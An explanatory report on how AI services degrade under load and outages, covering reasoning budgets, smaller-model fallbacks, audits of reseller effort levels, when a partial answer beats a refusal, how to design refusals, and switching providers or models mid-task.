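Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is often much longer than the answer. Reasoning usually improves the result on hard problems, but under load it may make the answer too late to use. *Late but Valuable* (2026) describes a test with the small open model Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The share of answers with reasoning that were valid and on time fell from 79.2% with 8 requests at once to 1.4% with 56. At the higher load, the GPU could produce about 600 tokens per answer in 45 seconds, but the median answer with reasoning needed about 1,260. The extra load barely delayed answers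 without reasoning.

*LASER*, a system for small servers close to the user, therefore gives each request a reasoning budget that shrinks as load rises. According to *LASER* (2026), the budget in reasoning steps is

budget = base × difficulty factor × min(1, target load / current load)

with a minimum of at least two steps. At twice the target load, every budget is half as large. The difficulty factor depends on the length of the prompt and reaches its default maximum at 275 tokens. This would not work for agents, because nearly all of their prompts would count as maximally difficult. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) proposes a separate budget for each type of task, which makes more sense, since some tasks gain much more from extra reasoning than others.

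Commercial models usually offer effort levels such as low, medium and high, but an operator can't rely on these for a fixed saving. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, found that several recent models reason at length on hard problems even at low effort. Claude Fable 5.2, set to low, used 15,680 tokens to add up the digits of a 3,840-digit number. A hard cap on tokens guarantees a saving, but it can stop the model before it reaches a conclusion.

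### Smaller models and fewer experts

A service can switch to a smaller model, which needs less computation per token and usually less memory. *Learned Best-Effort LLM Serving* (Jha, Hooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a router trained to adjust the quality of service to the load and the mix of tasks. The router kept the service available at more than ten times the request rate that a fixed setup could handle. If it can, a service should switch an agent's model between tasks, because the smaller model can't normally use the larger one's KV cache. After a switch in the middle of a task, the smaller model would have to prefill the whole history just when the GPUs are busiest.

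The service can also keep the same model but store its cache at lower precision. With one byte per number instead of two, the GPU in the Llama example would have room for 71 requests of 12,000 tokens instead of 35. Cheng and colleagues warn that such compression can make answers less accurate.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, so a service can also cut the number of experts it runs. Each layer contains a number of small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. A large batch uses almost all the experts, but many of them process only one or two tokens. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BrownoutServe*, trained substitutes that each imitate a group of two, four or eight experts. Under load, the busiest experts keep their tokens and the substitutes take the rest. For example, if eight experts have 20 tokens to process, the three busiest might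 keep 12 while two substitutes handle the other 8. The GPU then runs five networks instead of eight.

A controller sets the share of tokens that the original experts must process. If responses are too slow, it multiplies that share by 0.8. Once they are comfortably fast again, it raises the share by 10 percentage points at a time.

In the main test, Hu and colleagues doubled the traffic to a small model with 60 experts per layer. On one set of chatbot conversations, 98.85% of output tokens missed their latency target under vLLM, compared with 8.57% under BrownoutServe. The paper reports this difference of 90.28 percentage points, measured in tokens rather than requests, as a 90.28% reduction. The comparison also favored BrownoutServe because the researchers had removed vLLM's usual optimization for mixtures of experts. In separate throughput tests, BrownoutServe produced up to 107% more tokens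 per second than this modified vLLM but only 7–32% more than the regular version.

Hu and colleagues measured accuracy separately, on four sets of mostly multiple-choice questions. At the settings the controller chose during the burst, accuracy fell by at most about 4% on average. It fell by nearly 16% when groups of eight experts were replaced completely, with the largest drops on the harder question sets. These tests don't show what happens to code, tool calls or long texts. A multiple-choice answer takes only a few tokens, but an early mistake in a long answer can affect everything after it.

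### Anthropic's cuts to Claude Code

In spring 2026, Anthropic made three similar cuts to Claude Code to shorten waits, save tokens or make the agent less wordy. These were product changes, not responses to overload, but they show what such cuts can do to real work. The company explained them in April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and an effort selector to remind them they could change the setting, but most kept the default. On 7 April, it restored high effort as the default and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff". When a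 service lowers a default, it in practice lowers quality for most users, even if they can raise the setting again.

The second change, on 26 March, concerned sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The cache for such a session has expired, so the next request needs a full prefill anyway. Anthropic wanted to reduce the computation for that prefill by deleting the model's older reasoning once, but a bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost the reasoning behind its earlier actions, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The repeated deletions also increased computation by keeping the server from reusing its cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits sooner than expected.

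On 16 April, Anthropic told the agent to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. This supports Reddy and colleagues' decision to exempt code. BeLLMan's limits were also much gentler, shortening each answer by a small share of its expected length.

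Anthropic has said that it does not make such cuts to save capacity. Its status notice *Model output quality* (September 2025), published after weeks of complaints, states that "we never intentionally degrade model quality as a result of demand or other factors". The company blamed two bugs, one of which had affected some requests for a month. The April report repeated that the company never intentionally degrades its models and added that the API had not been affected.

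These statements are compatible with what happened to Claude Code, because a default setting or a standing instruction can weaken the answers without any change to the model. They also fit Anthropic's known response to peak demand in March 2026, when it tightened usage limits. But a promise about intentions does not cover bugs, and outsiders have few ways to check it.

### Why lost quality is hard to detect

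Refused requests produce errors and slow ones raise response times, but a weaker answer arrives on time and is recorded as a success. Complaints are an unreliable signal because they never stop. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* mentions similar complaints about Claude in August 2024 and about GPT-4 in 2023. In March 2026, Anthropic at first could not distinguish the reports about Claude Code from normal variation in feedback.

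Small losses also take a lot of data to confirm. Suppose an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 2,900 tasks before the change and another 2,900 after it. A developer who gives the agent ten tasks a day would need more than nine months to collect each set. Repeating the same tasks before and after reduces the number somewhat.

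The best-known suspicion is that models get worse at busy times of day. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked one version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They concluded that daily and weekly rhythms explained about 20% of the variation in its average score and suggested server load as a possible reason.

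Their own figures make this doubtful. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so chance alone would give averages of ten scores a variance of 0.260² / 10 = 0.0068. Their results imply a variance of about 0.0069, which leaves almost nothing for a rhythm to explain. They also tested nearly 90 frequencies at a threshold that chance exceeds 5% of the time, which should produce about four apparent rhythms by itself. They found six, none of them at 24 hours. The study did not measure load, so it neither shows that GPT-4o got worse under load nor rules out a small effect.

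Zhang and colleagues saw the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash at low effort vary between 71% and 87% on four dates about two weeks apart. Chance may explain much of this variation if each audit used only the 30 to 40 problems typically needed for that model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that the speed at which companies served open models changed over time, but speed is weak evidence of answer quality.

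The evidence is better for hidden cuts by resellers, which pass customers' requests on to the model's provider. Zhang and colleagues developed a test that sends the same problem twice in random order, once at the effort level the customer pays for and once at a lower one. If the reseller secretly treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be better, and the answer to the higher-effort request would win seven times in a row only 0.8% of the time. A long run of wins is therefore evidence that the customer gets what they paid for.

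Six of seven resellers failed the test for at least one model. Of 89 audits, 20 failed, 9 because the paid requests got too little reasoning and 11 because the cheap ones apparently got too much. Too much reasoning raises the bill when customers pay by the token. The table shows four resellers of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

| Reseller | Score at paid effort | Score at low effort | Response time, paid / low | Finding |
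|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.06 | 9.2 s / 1.3 s | Passed |
| B | 1.00 | 0.11 | 14.3 s / 1.7 s | Passed |
| C | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.7 s / 1.8 s | Too little reasoning at paid effort |
| G | 1.00 | 0.93 | 9.6 s / 7.8 s | Too much reasoning at low effort |

Response time would have exposed resellers C and G, but it is easy to fake. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the effort on their own test service and added a delay, responses took 31.6 seconds, close to the 34.1 seconds for honest service. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) likewise treats response time only as a supporting clue, because load and network conditions also affect it.

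The audit examines resellers' business practices and would miss many cuts made under load. It compares a service with itself at one moment, so if a provider moved all requests to a smaller model, the paid answers could still be better than the cheap ones and the service would pass. To find such a cut, a tester has to ask the live service the same questions at busy and quiet hours for weeks and record response times as a rough measure of load. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend running a copy of an open model on private hardware for comparison, because any regular pattern caused by shared servers should disappear there.

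The tests also have to match how customers use the service. Anthropic's reviews and automated tests missed the 26 March bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from its staff. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use the public version, run broad evaluations for every change to the standing instructions, and gradually introduce any change that could reduce quality.

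A provider can measure the effect of its own cuts far more easily than an outsider can. If it exempts a random 5% of requests from a cut and scores the answers in both groups, it can measure the loss in quality while the cut is in force, and changes in traffic will affect both groups alike. The provider also knows which cuts applied to each answer and could report them in the response, next to the field that gives the reason the answer stopped. An agent's software could then repeat an important step later at full quality.

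## When is a partial answer better than a refusal?

Lowering the quality of an answer makes sense only if users are better off with a weaker answer than with none, and that depends on what the answer lacks. Suppose a buyer asks an AI service which of ten suppliers can deliver a part by Friday. An overloaded service might give an incomplete answer because it checked only six suppliers. It might give a less accurate one because it switched to a smaller model, which covered all ten but got two delivery dates wrong. Its answer might be out of date because it relied on yesterday's stock lists. Or it might do everything properly but reply after the buyer had to place the order.

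An engineer could call an incomplete, wrong, outdated or late answer "partial", but each does a different kind of harm. If a service checks only six of ten suppliers and names them, the buyer can phone the other four. If it gives a wrong delivery date, the buyer can't tell from the answer that the date is wrong. An old stock list does little damage if stocks change slowly and the answer gives the list's date. A late answer may be useless even if it is complete and correct. An incomplete search can also produce a wrong answer if the service reports only the cheapest of the six suppliers, because one of the other four may be cheaper.

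### Harvest and yield

Fox and Brewer (1999), in *Harvest, yield, and scalable tolerant systems*, proposed two measures of what a struggling service gives up. Brewer (2001), in *Lessons from Giant-Scale Services*, defines them as

yield = requests completed / requests received

harvest = data the answer reflects / all the data

Brewer, who co-founded the search company Inktomi, observed that when a service runs at its limit, the data it handles per request multiplied by the requests per second stays roughly constant. If the supplier service can check 1,000 suppliers a second and a full answer requires ten, it can fully answer 100 requests a second. At 200 requests a second, it can refuse half of them, for a yield of 50% and a harvest of 100%. It can also answer them all by checking only five suppliers for each, for a yield of 100% and a harvest of 50%. Inktomi's disaster plan used the second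 approach, halving the data behind each search.

The trade-off is less exact for a language model. Brewer limited the principle to services whose bottleneck is moving data, but a model that receives half as many search results still has to write the whole answer.

Brewer counts out-of-date data as reduced harvest, but neither harvest nor yield measures accuracy. The smaller model that misreads two delivery dates scores 100% on both. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Microsoft's search engine Bing. A new feature had increased calls to a shared model server, and a spike of less than ten minutes then pushed one data centre past its limit. The model server reduced its own work and stayed up, but dependent services kept calling it and ran into delays and errors. Search relevance fell by 1.11 points on Bing's scale. The share of repeated searches that returned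 identical results fell from about 90% to 63% and took more than four hours to recover.

Bing now switches all its services together between six states that engineers have tested in advance. Relevance has since dropped by less than 0.5 points, even when load exceeded twice the normal peak. Testing in advance matters because a busy service can record which data it skipped but can't easily measure what difference the data would have made. *Obtaining and Managing Answer Quality for Online Data-Intensive Services*, by Kelley, Stewart and colleagues, also describes this problem.

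### A rule for choosing

Once a service knows roughly how good its degraded answers are, it can compare them with a refusal. Let p be the chance that the degraded answer is right, B the benefit of a right answer, and H the harm if somebody acts on a wrong one. Let d be the chance that the user catches an error before acting on it, and R the value of a refusal. The service should answer if

p × B − (1 − p) × (1 − d) × H > R

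Say the degraded answers are right 85% of the time. A right answer is worth 1, acting on a wrong one costs 10, and a refusal is worth 0.3 because the user can ask elsewhere. If users never catch errors, the answer is worth

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1 × 10 = −0.65

and the service should refuse. If they catch 80% of errors, the answer is worth

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.55

and the service should answer. The two options break even when users catch about 63% of errors. If users catch none, the model has to be right about 94% of the time.

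The value of refusing depends on how long the shortage lasts. If full service will return in ten minutes and the user can wait, a refusal may be worth 0.8, which beats even the answer worth 0.55. In an outage that lasts all day, a refusal may be worth almost nothing. A service should refuse more readily in a short overload than in a long one. It should also add to R the value of the freed GPU time to other users, since giving one person a mediocre answer may prevent another from getting a good one.

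Nobody knows these quantities precisely, and the rule leaves out some drawbacks. Checking takes time, and a user who catches an error still has no answer. Errors also discourage people from using the AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 577 people in which those who saw more errors used the AI less afterwards.

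### How often people catch errors

Services often attach a warning to an uncertain answer. Under the rule, the warning helps only to the extent that it raises d, because it doesn't make the answer more accurate or a mistake less harmful.

An experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) comes close to measuring d. About 400 people first answered logic questions from a law-school admission test on their own. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers had selected the advice so that about half of it was wrong. The first two columns of figures cover cases where the advice differed from the person's own answer. The last two apply the rule with the values above, first as it stands and then assuming that a right answer is worth nothing if the user ignores it.

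| Shown with the advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice followed | Value by the rule | Value if users ignore some right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 66% | 0.01 | −0.28 |
| A general reminder to verify | 56% | 71% | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | 62% | 52% | 0.28 | −0.13 |

Both warnings helped people reject wrong advice, but neither helped enough to make answering better than a refusal worth 0.3. Highlighting also seemed to make people less likely to follow correct advice, though that difference could be due to chance. When the same people estimated the number of objects in a picture, neither warning reliably improved their judgement about when to follow the advice.

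These rates are probably optimistic for everyday use. The participants had already worked out their own answers, but someone who asks a chatbot because they have no idea has nothing to compare its answer with. People may also stop noticing a reminder that appears every time.

Other evidence on general warnings is discouraging. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on AI errors and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, telling people to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice helped in only one of four experiments. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels on a flattering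 chatbot changed what people thought of it but not how far its advice swayed them.

Users do better when a notice tells them where to look for errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. They also found that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier, while explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) similarly reports that people accepted more answers when a model explained them and fewer, sometimes too few, when they saw passages from the source document.

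This favours a specific notice on a degraded answer, such as "Checked six of ten suppliers; Adler, Brandt, Costa and Dunn are missing", over a general one such as "This answer may be incomplete". The experiments concern AI errors in general, so the specific notice's advantage during an overload is an inference. Users should at least take longer to start ignoring a notice that appears only when something is missing than one that is always there.

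### The rule applied to four requests

**A partial search summary** is usually worth giving. If the loss from acting on a wrong summary is 2 instead of 10, the answer in the example is worth 0.55 even if nobody checks it. If the service has to shorten the summary, it should keep the links so users can catch errors. The exception is a question where finding nothing counts as an answer. If somebody asks whether a child's car seat has been recalled and the service searches only half of its sources, "no recall found" could be dangerously wrong. The service should then name the sources it didn't search, or refuse.

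Whether a service should return a degraded code change depends on whether the change is less accurate or incomplete. Tests and a reviewer can catch many of a weaker model's mistakes before the code is in use, so a less accurate change may be worth returning. But a change that renames a function in only six of the ten files that use it will probably break the program, so the service should deliver the whole change or none of it. If the overload has also taken down the system that runs the tests, mistakes are less likely to be caught, and the change should wait.

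A medication question, such as whether a painkiller is safe with a blood thinner, calls for much more caution. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people five pieces of health advice that the researchers considered wrong. Between 42% and 77% of participants recognised the advice as inaccurate, depending on the scenario. If a wrong answer is assigned a harm of 100 and the other values stay the same, a model would have to be right 97–99% of the time to justify answering. An operator should not assume that a smaller model, or one with less time to reason, reaches that level. It is better to decline the question and refer the person to a pharmacist, and the referral makes the refusal more valuable.

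When someone writes that they are thinking of suicide, a refusal can do serious harm. An error message may end the person's only attempt to get help, so R is far below zero. A weak model's improvised reply could also do great harm. The service can avoid both by immediately sending a fixed message that experts wrote in advance, with the number of a crisis line and a way to reach a person. This takes hardly any computing power. Denecke and Gabarron similarly recommend automatic escalation when a user describes alarming symptoms.

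An overloaded service often refuses a request before any model has processed it, so it can't separate urgent messages from the rest. An app that people use for health or companionship should therefore include emergency contacts in every refusal.

A wrong answer does more harm in a pharmacy app than in a film guide. The developer knows which app a request serves, but the provider sees only the request's text. Providers could let developers state with each request whether they accept a degraded answer and which kind. For example, a service that lists suppliers might accept an incomplete list but not an answer from a smaller model.

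### Answers that no person reads

Often the answer goes straight to another program. Suppose a company uses a model to sort 1,000 customer messages every night, and a second program counts the refund requests. One night the model service is overloaded and returns results for only 600 messages. If 10% of the messages ask for refunds, the second program counts about 60 requests instead of 100, and a manager may conclude that a product has improved.

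A person who opened the file might notice that it was short, but the program receives a valid list and a success code. Unless its developer added a check, the missing items go undetected and d is zero. The same applies to an old price or a weaker model's guess, which arrives in the same format as a good answer. If the service returns "Sorry, I could only process some of these" as ordinary text, the program may ignore it or treat it as data.

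A partial response needs separate fields that a program can test: whether the result is complete, how many items it covers and which are missing, how old the data is, and which model or steps the service left out. If the program passes the result on, it has to include these fields. Otherwise a report based on the partial result will look complete to everyone who reads it later.

The web has already tried an optional marker of this kind. http.dev's *Warning* describes a header, a line of information sent with a web response, that could flag an out-of-date or altered copy. The header was later removed from the standard because, according to Requestly's *Warning*, few systems generated it or showed it to users.

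If programs can ignore a marker that identifies partial results, they are likely to do so. A safer design returns an error unless the caller has opted in to partial results. Older programs written without knowledge of the marker then stop instead of continuing with bad data. This loses some useful partial answers, but developers who want them can change one setting.

### Should users know that an answer is degraded?

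The main argument for labeling partial answers is that users can't judge an answer properly without knowing how the service produced it. They may also have paid for the full version. Labeling would help the provider too, because users often suspect hidden cuts at busy times. If a provider reliably announces real cuts, users have some reason to believe that an unlabeled answer is a normal one.

A notice that the service is busy is unlikely to excuse a harmful answer that the company chose to send. Blanchard and colleagues discuss *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though another part of its website had the correct information.

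Constant notices have a drawback, however. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans in which 70% already believed that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents preferred advice to check the results over general statements that AI can be wrong, and some wanted to know how to check. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked at least sometimes. But this figure is self-reported, and some said they checked only when a result looked suspicious, which doesn't catch errors that look right.

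The other objection to a public notice is security, but secrecy gains the provider little because attackers can already measure response times and count errors. A notice would show an attacker who is flooding the service whether the attack is working, and it might also reveal when a weaker model, which may be easier to manipulate, is handling requests. Without a notice, however, ordinary users are left uninformed.

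A provider can avoid much of the conflict between informing users and protecting its service by disclosing what happened to the answer but not the state of its machines. A user who reads "This answer doesn't include today's news" knows what to check, while "GPU memory is at 96%" mainly helps an attacker. The service should show users a notice when the cut could change what they do with the answer, and it can give developers a complete record in the response's data fields. If the notice has to appear for several hours every day, the degraded mode has become part of the normal product, and the provider should describe it that way to customers before they pay.

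### What a good refusal contains

A refusal is more useful if it comes immediately, while the user still has time to go elsewhere. The service should send a fixed text with an error code. Having a model write the refusal uses computing power that is already scarce, and if the refusal is sent as an ordinary successful response, programs may mistake it for an answer.

The refusal should also give the true cause, because the right reaction depends on it. Codex users who received false quota errors in OpenAI's outage of 2 June had no way to know that slowing down wouldn't help. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, proposes a common format for such information. It would let a server state a customer's limits in its responses, for example 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day, so that a program can slow down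 before it exceeds them. It also defines three causes of a refusal that a program can recognise: the customer has used up a quota, the service temporarily has less capacity, or the server has detected abnormal use. A customer might buy a larger quota in the first case, wait in the second, and look for a runaway agent in the third.

The refusal should also give a time to try again. According to http.dev's *Retry-After*, this header gives the time the service should be available again with a 503 error, and the time the customer's limit resets with a 429 error. The service should base the time on its backlog and vary it between clients, for the same reason clients add jitter to their retries.

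People need to see the retry time in the message, because their software may not act on the Retry-After header. Firefox ignores the header on a 503, according to a bug report that was still open after 21 years (boozai, in *Retry-After sent with HTTP 503 response is ignored*).

Finally, the user needs to know what has already happened and what they can do instead. A chat service might write: "Too many people are using the service right now. We have saved your question and haven't charged you. You can try again after 14:20, have us email you the full answer tonight, or get a short answer now from a smaller model without web search." This lets users choose between a late answer and a less accurate one, a choice they can usually make better than the service can. If the request involved an action, such as placing an order, the service must also tell users whether the action went through, so that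 they don't order twice.

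## What should take over when the AI service is unavailable?

Developers can often arrange a replacement in advance so that users never see a refusal. The options, from most to least like the original, are the same model in another region, another model from the same provider, a model from another provider, a stored answer, fixed rules, and a person. Developers can also choose to have no replacement. The closest replacements give the best answers, but they are also the most likely to fail along with the original because they share the most with it.

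### Another region or another model

Switching to the same model in another region requires no new prompts or quality tests, but that region needs spare capacity and current copies of the users' data. If three regions share the traffic equally and one fails, each of the others gets 50% more traffic. Regions that ran at 60% of capacity then run at 90%, but regions that ran at 70% would need 105%. OpenAI had this problem when its cloud provider took one copy of a ChatGPT database offline for maintenance. Traffic moved to the remaining copies, and OpenAI found that retries between its own services added to the load. Switching regions also doesn't help if a faulty configuration has reached all of them. After the network failure of 23 July, OpenAI promised to run more services in several regions and to test its recovery from losing one.

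Another model from the same provider uses the same account and API. Switching to it is enough when only one model is affected, as with Sonnet 4.5 on 21 January. It may not help when a shared system such as login fails, which happened in six of the fifteen outages described earlier.

Switching to a second provider avoids these shared systems. The customer needs an account there, a contract that covers its data, a large enough quota, tested prompts, the same safety checks, and software that makes the switch. The second provider may also be down.

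### The outages of 3 September 2026

Errors in Claude began at about 13:23 UTC and in Grok at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT and Codex followed more than an hour later. Ticong (2026) compared the companies' timelines in eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were disrupted together for 93 minutes, apparently counting from 14:43. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) starts OpenAI's incident at 14:58, when the company posted its first notice, which would shorten the overlap to 78 minutes. Users also complained about Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage.

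OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners", and Anthropic had announced a computing deal with SpaceX earlier in the year, so Claude and Grok may have shared hardware that failed. This would not explain ChatGPT's later outage. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, found no verified evidence that customers leaving Claude had brought ChatGPT down. They could in principle have overloaded it, but the routing error OpenAI reported is a different cause.

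The overlap may have been less serious for companies than for people using the chatbots. OpenAI's notice lists ChatGPT and Codex but not the API, so programs that switched from Claude to OpenAI's API may still have received answers.

A second provider is less valuable if its outages tend to coincide with the first one's. Suppose two providers are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If the second is down during a tenth of the first one's outages, both are down for almost 9 hours a year. The second provider still covers 90% of the first one's downtime, which is usually worth paying for, but the remaining downtime is ten times what it would be if the failures were independent.

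### When one provider's customers arrive at another

Failures can also spread from one provider to another when customers switch. Suppose provider A handles 1,000 requests a second and fails. Provider B can handle 500 and already receives 400, so it has room for a tenth of A's traffic. If a fifth of A's traffic switches automatically, B receives 600 requests a second and its queue grows by 100 every second. After five minutes, 30,000 requests are waiting, which is a minute's work for B. B's own customers have to wait too, and those with a fallback may move to provider C.

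Agents make this worse because B has none of their history in its cache. In Zheng and colleagues' data, a typical request had 70,000 tokens, and caching left only about 1,300 of them to process. On an agent's first call, B has to prefill all 70,000, more than fifty times as many. B could therefore become overloaded with fewer requests than it seems to have room for.

Providers do have trouble when many new users arrive. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes an outage while ChatGPT users were trying out Claude, though the API was mostly unaffected. One morning in June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity were all down. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* attributes Perplexity's problems to a surge in requests.

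Even if B has room, its rate limits may stop a customer from quickly moving traffic there. Under OpenAI's rule of 50% growth every 15 minutes, a customer who normally sends it 1 million tokens a minute and suddenly needs to send 20 million would take about two hours to reach that rate. Nine of the fifteen outages described earlier ended sooner. A customer who starts from 5 million would need about an hour. It therefore helps to keep a substantial share of traffic at the second provider, or to move only the most urgent tasks.

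### What breaks when an agent changes model

A chatbot can answer a new question with a different model fairly easily. An agent in the middle of a task also has to pass its history to the new model, and that history may include dozens of tool calls. Providers use different formats for these calls, so software has to translate them. The history may also be too long for the new model. A session of 300,000 tokens doesn't fit into a context window of 200,000, and the model that would normally summarise it is unavailable.

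Some of the agent's history can't be transferred to the new model. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) note in *New Model, Old Habits* that the current Claude, GPT and Gemini models do not reveal their raw reasoning through their standard APIs. The new model therefore receives a record of what the agent did but often not why, much like Claude Code after a bug deleted its older reasoning.

Prompts are a smaller obstacle to switching models than one might expect, as long as somebody has tested them. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced the model behind a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The service needs answers in a fixed XML format so that other software can read them. Two candidate models could not produce this format reliably, and a third could only after the engineers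 added examples to the prompt. Otherwise the old prompt worked well. The team tried to improve it for one of the new models, both by hand and with automatic tools, but no version was clearly better overall. Availability limited the choice more, because only one of the five finalists ran in all the regions Verint needed, and that model could not process files.

How well a prompt transfers depends on the two models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt optimised for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%, but other transfers brought no consistent benefit. Adapting a whole product to another model takes far longer than an outage lasts. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the company Tursio needed a couple of months for its first migration and a couple of weeks once it had a procedure.

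A model may also behave differently when another model has written the earlier part of a conversation. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested every pairing of nine models, with one model writing all the replies except the last and the other writing the last. On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, the success rate after a switch ranged from 8 percentage points lower to 13 points higher than when the second model wrote every reply. The difference was statistically significant for 18 of the 72 pairs, whereas chance alone would produce about four.

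Staying within one model family is not always safer. On a reading test, switching between GPT-5 models made almost no difference. But on the instruction test, GPT-5 nano did about 10 points better when a larger GPT-5 model had written the earlier replies. Some of that gain comes from the larger model's better replies, which also count towards the score.

The best evidence for agents comes from *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026), which ran coding agents 58,000 times on real software problems and switched models partway through many of the runs. The new model always kept the code changes made so far, and it also received either the full history, a summary it wrote itself, or nothing more. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in runs that lasted long enough for a switch. Haiku and Luna are the weaker, cheaper models.

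| Switch | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Full history | Summary | Code changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 54.6 | 75.8 | 65.6 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 63.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 80.4 | 75.4 |
| Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 69.6 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 58.7 | 83.7 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 79.7 |

A weaker model taking over did best with the full history, while a stronger one did best without it. Opus did worse taking over from Haiku with the full history than starting from scratch, and the average cost was $1.61 instead of $0.90, including the abandoned work.

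Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in agents that shop, plan trips and search the web, and suggest that the new model copies habits from the history it receives. After Qwen3.5-27B took over from a smaller version, it mentioned checking its work less often, almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model picked up good habits when it took over from the larger one. It completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks with the full history, compared with 14.7% with a summary.

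The replacement model in an outage is often weaker, so the agent should usually pass on the full history if it fits. When the original model returns, the agent switches back. For this switch from a weaker to a stronger model, Choi and colleagues tested a method that summarises only the weaker model's part of the history and keeps the stronger model's part unchanged. With repeated switches, it beat passing on the full history in all 16 combinations of models, tasks and starting order. These experiments switched models at planned points, but an outage can interrupt a tool call, so the new model must also check whether the last action took effect.

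### Stored answers and fixed rules

During an outage, a service can return stored answers without calling a model. For example, a company could save answers to its customers' 200 most common questions every night. This works for questions about opening hours but not for "Where is my parcel?". The software that matches questions to answers can also mistakenly treat "Can I cancel within 14 days?" and "Can I cancel after 14 days?" as the same question. Agents benefit little from stored answers because each call contains a different history. For requests that change something, AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* suggests a queue, so that the service can accept a request now and carry it out later.

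Fixed rules can handle new cases that resemble the ones their author expected. For example, a help desk might send every message containing "refund" to the billing team. That rule would miss a customer who writes "I want my money back", and somebody has to write such rules in advance and update them.

An AI can help write the rules while it is available. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compared a register of AI outages with activity on the Ethereum blockchain, where automated programs trade on price differences. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell by about a third. Programs already in use kept trading because they don't need to call a model for each trade. The blockchain doesn't record who uses AI, so the link is statistical, but it suggests that a task is much less exposed to outages if an AI writes a program for it than if the AI does the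 task itself each time.

### People as a fallback

People can handle cases that no rule covers, but there are rarely enough employees to take over all the work. If an AI service answers 1,000 customers an hour and ten employees can answer six each, the employees can take over 6% of the work, and the company has to decide in advance which 6% that will be.

They may also be out of practice, though the evidence is mixed and indirect. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it was down, which suggests they had learned from it. The drop in new trading programs, by contrast, suggests many developers waited or worked more slowly without AI. Neither result shows how well someone would do a job that an AI had fully taken over, because the support workers were still talking to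 customers every day.

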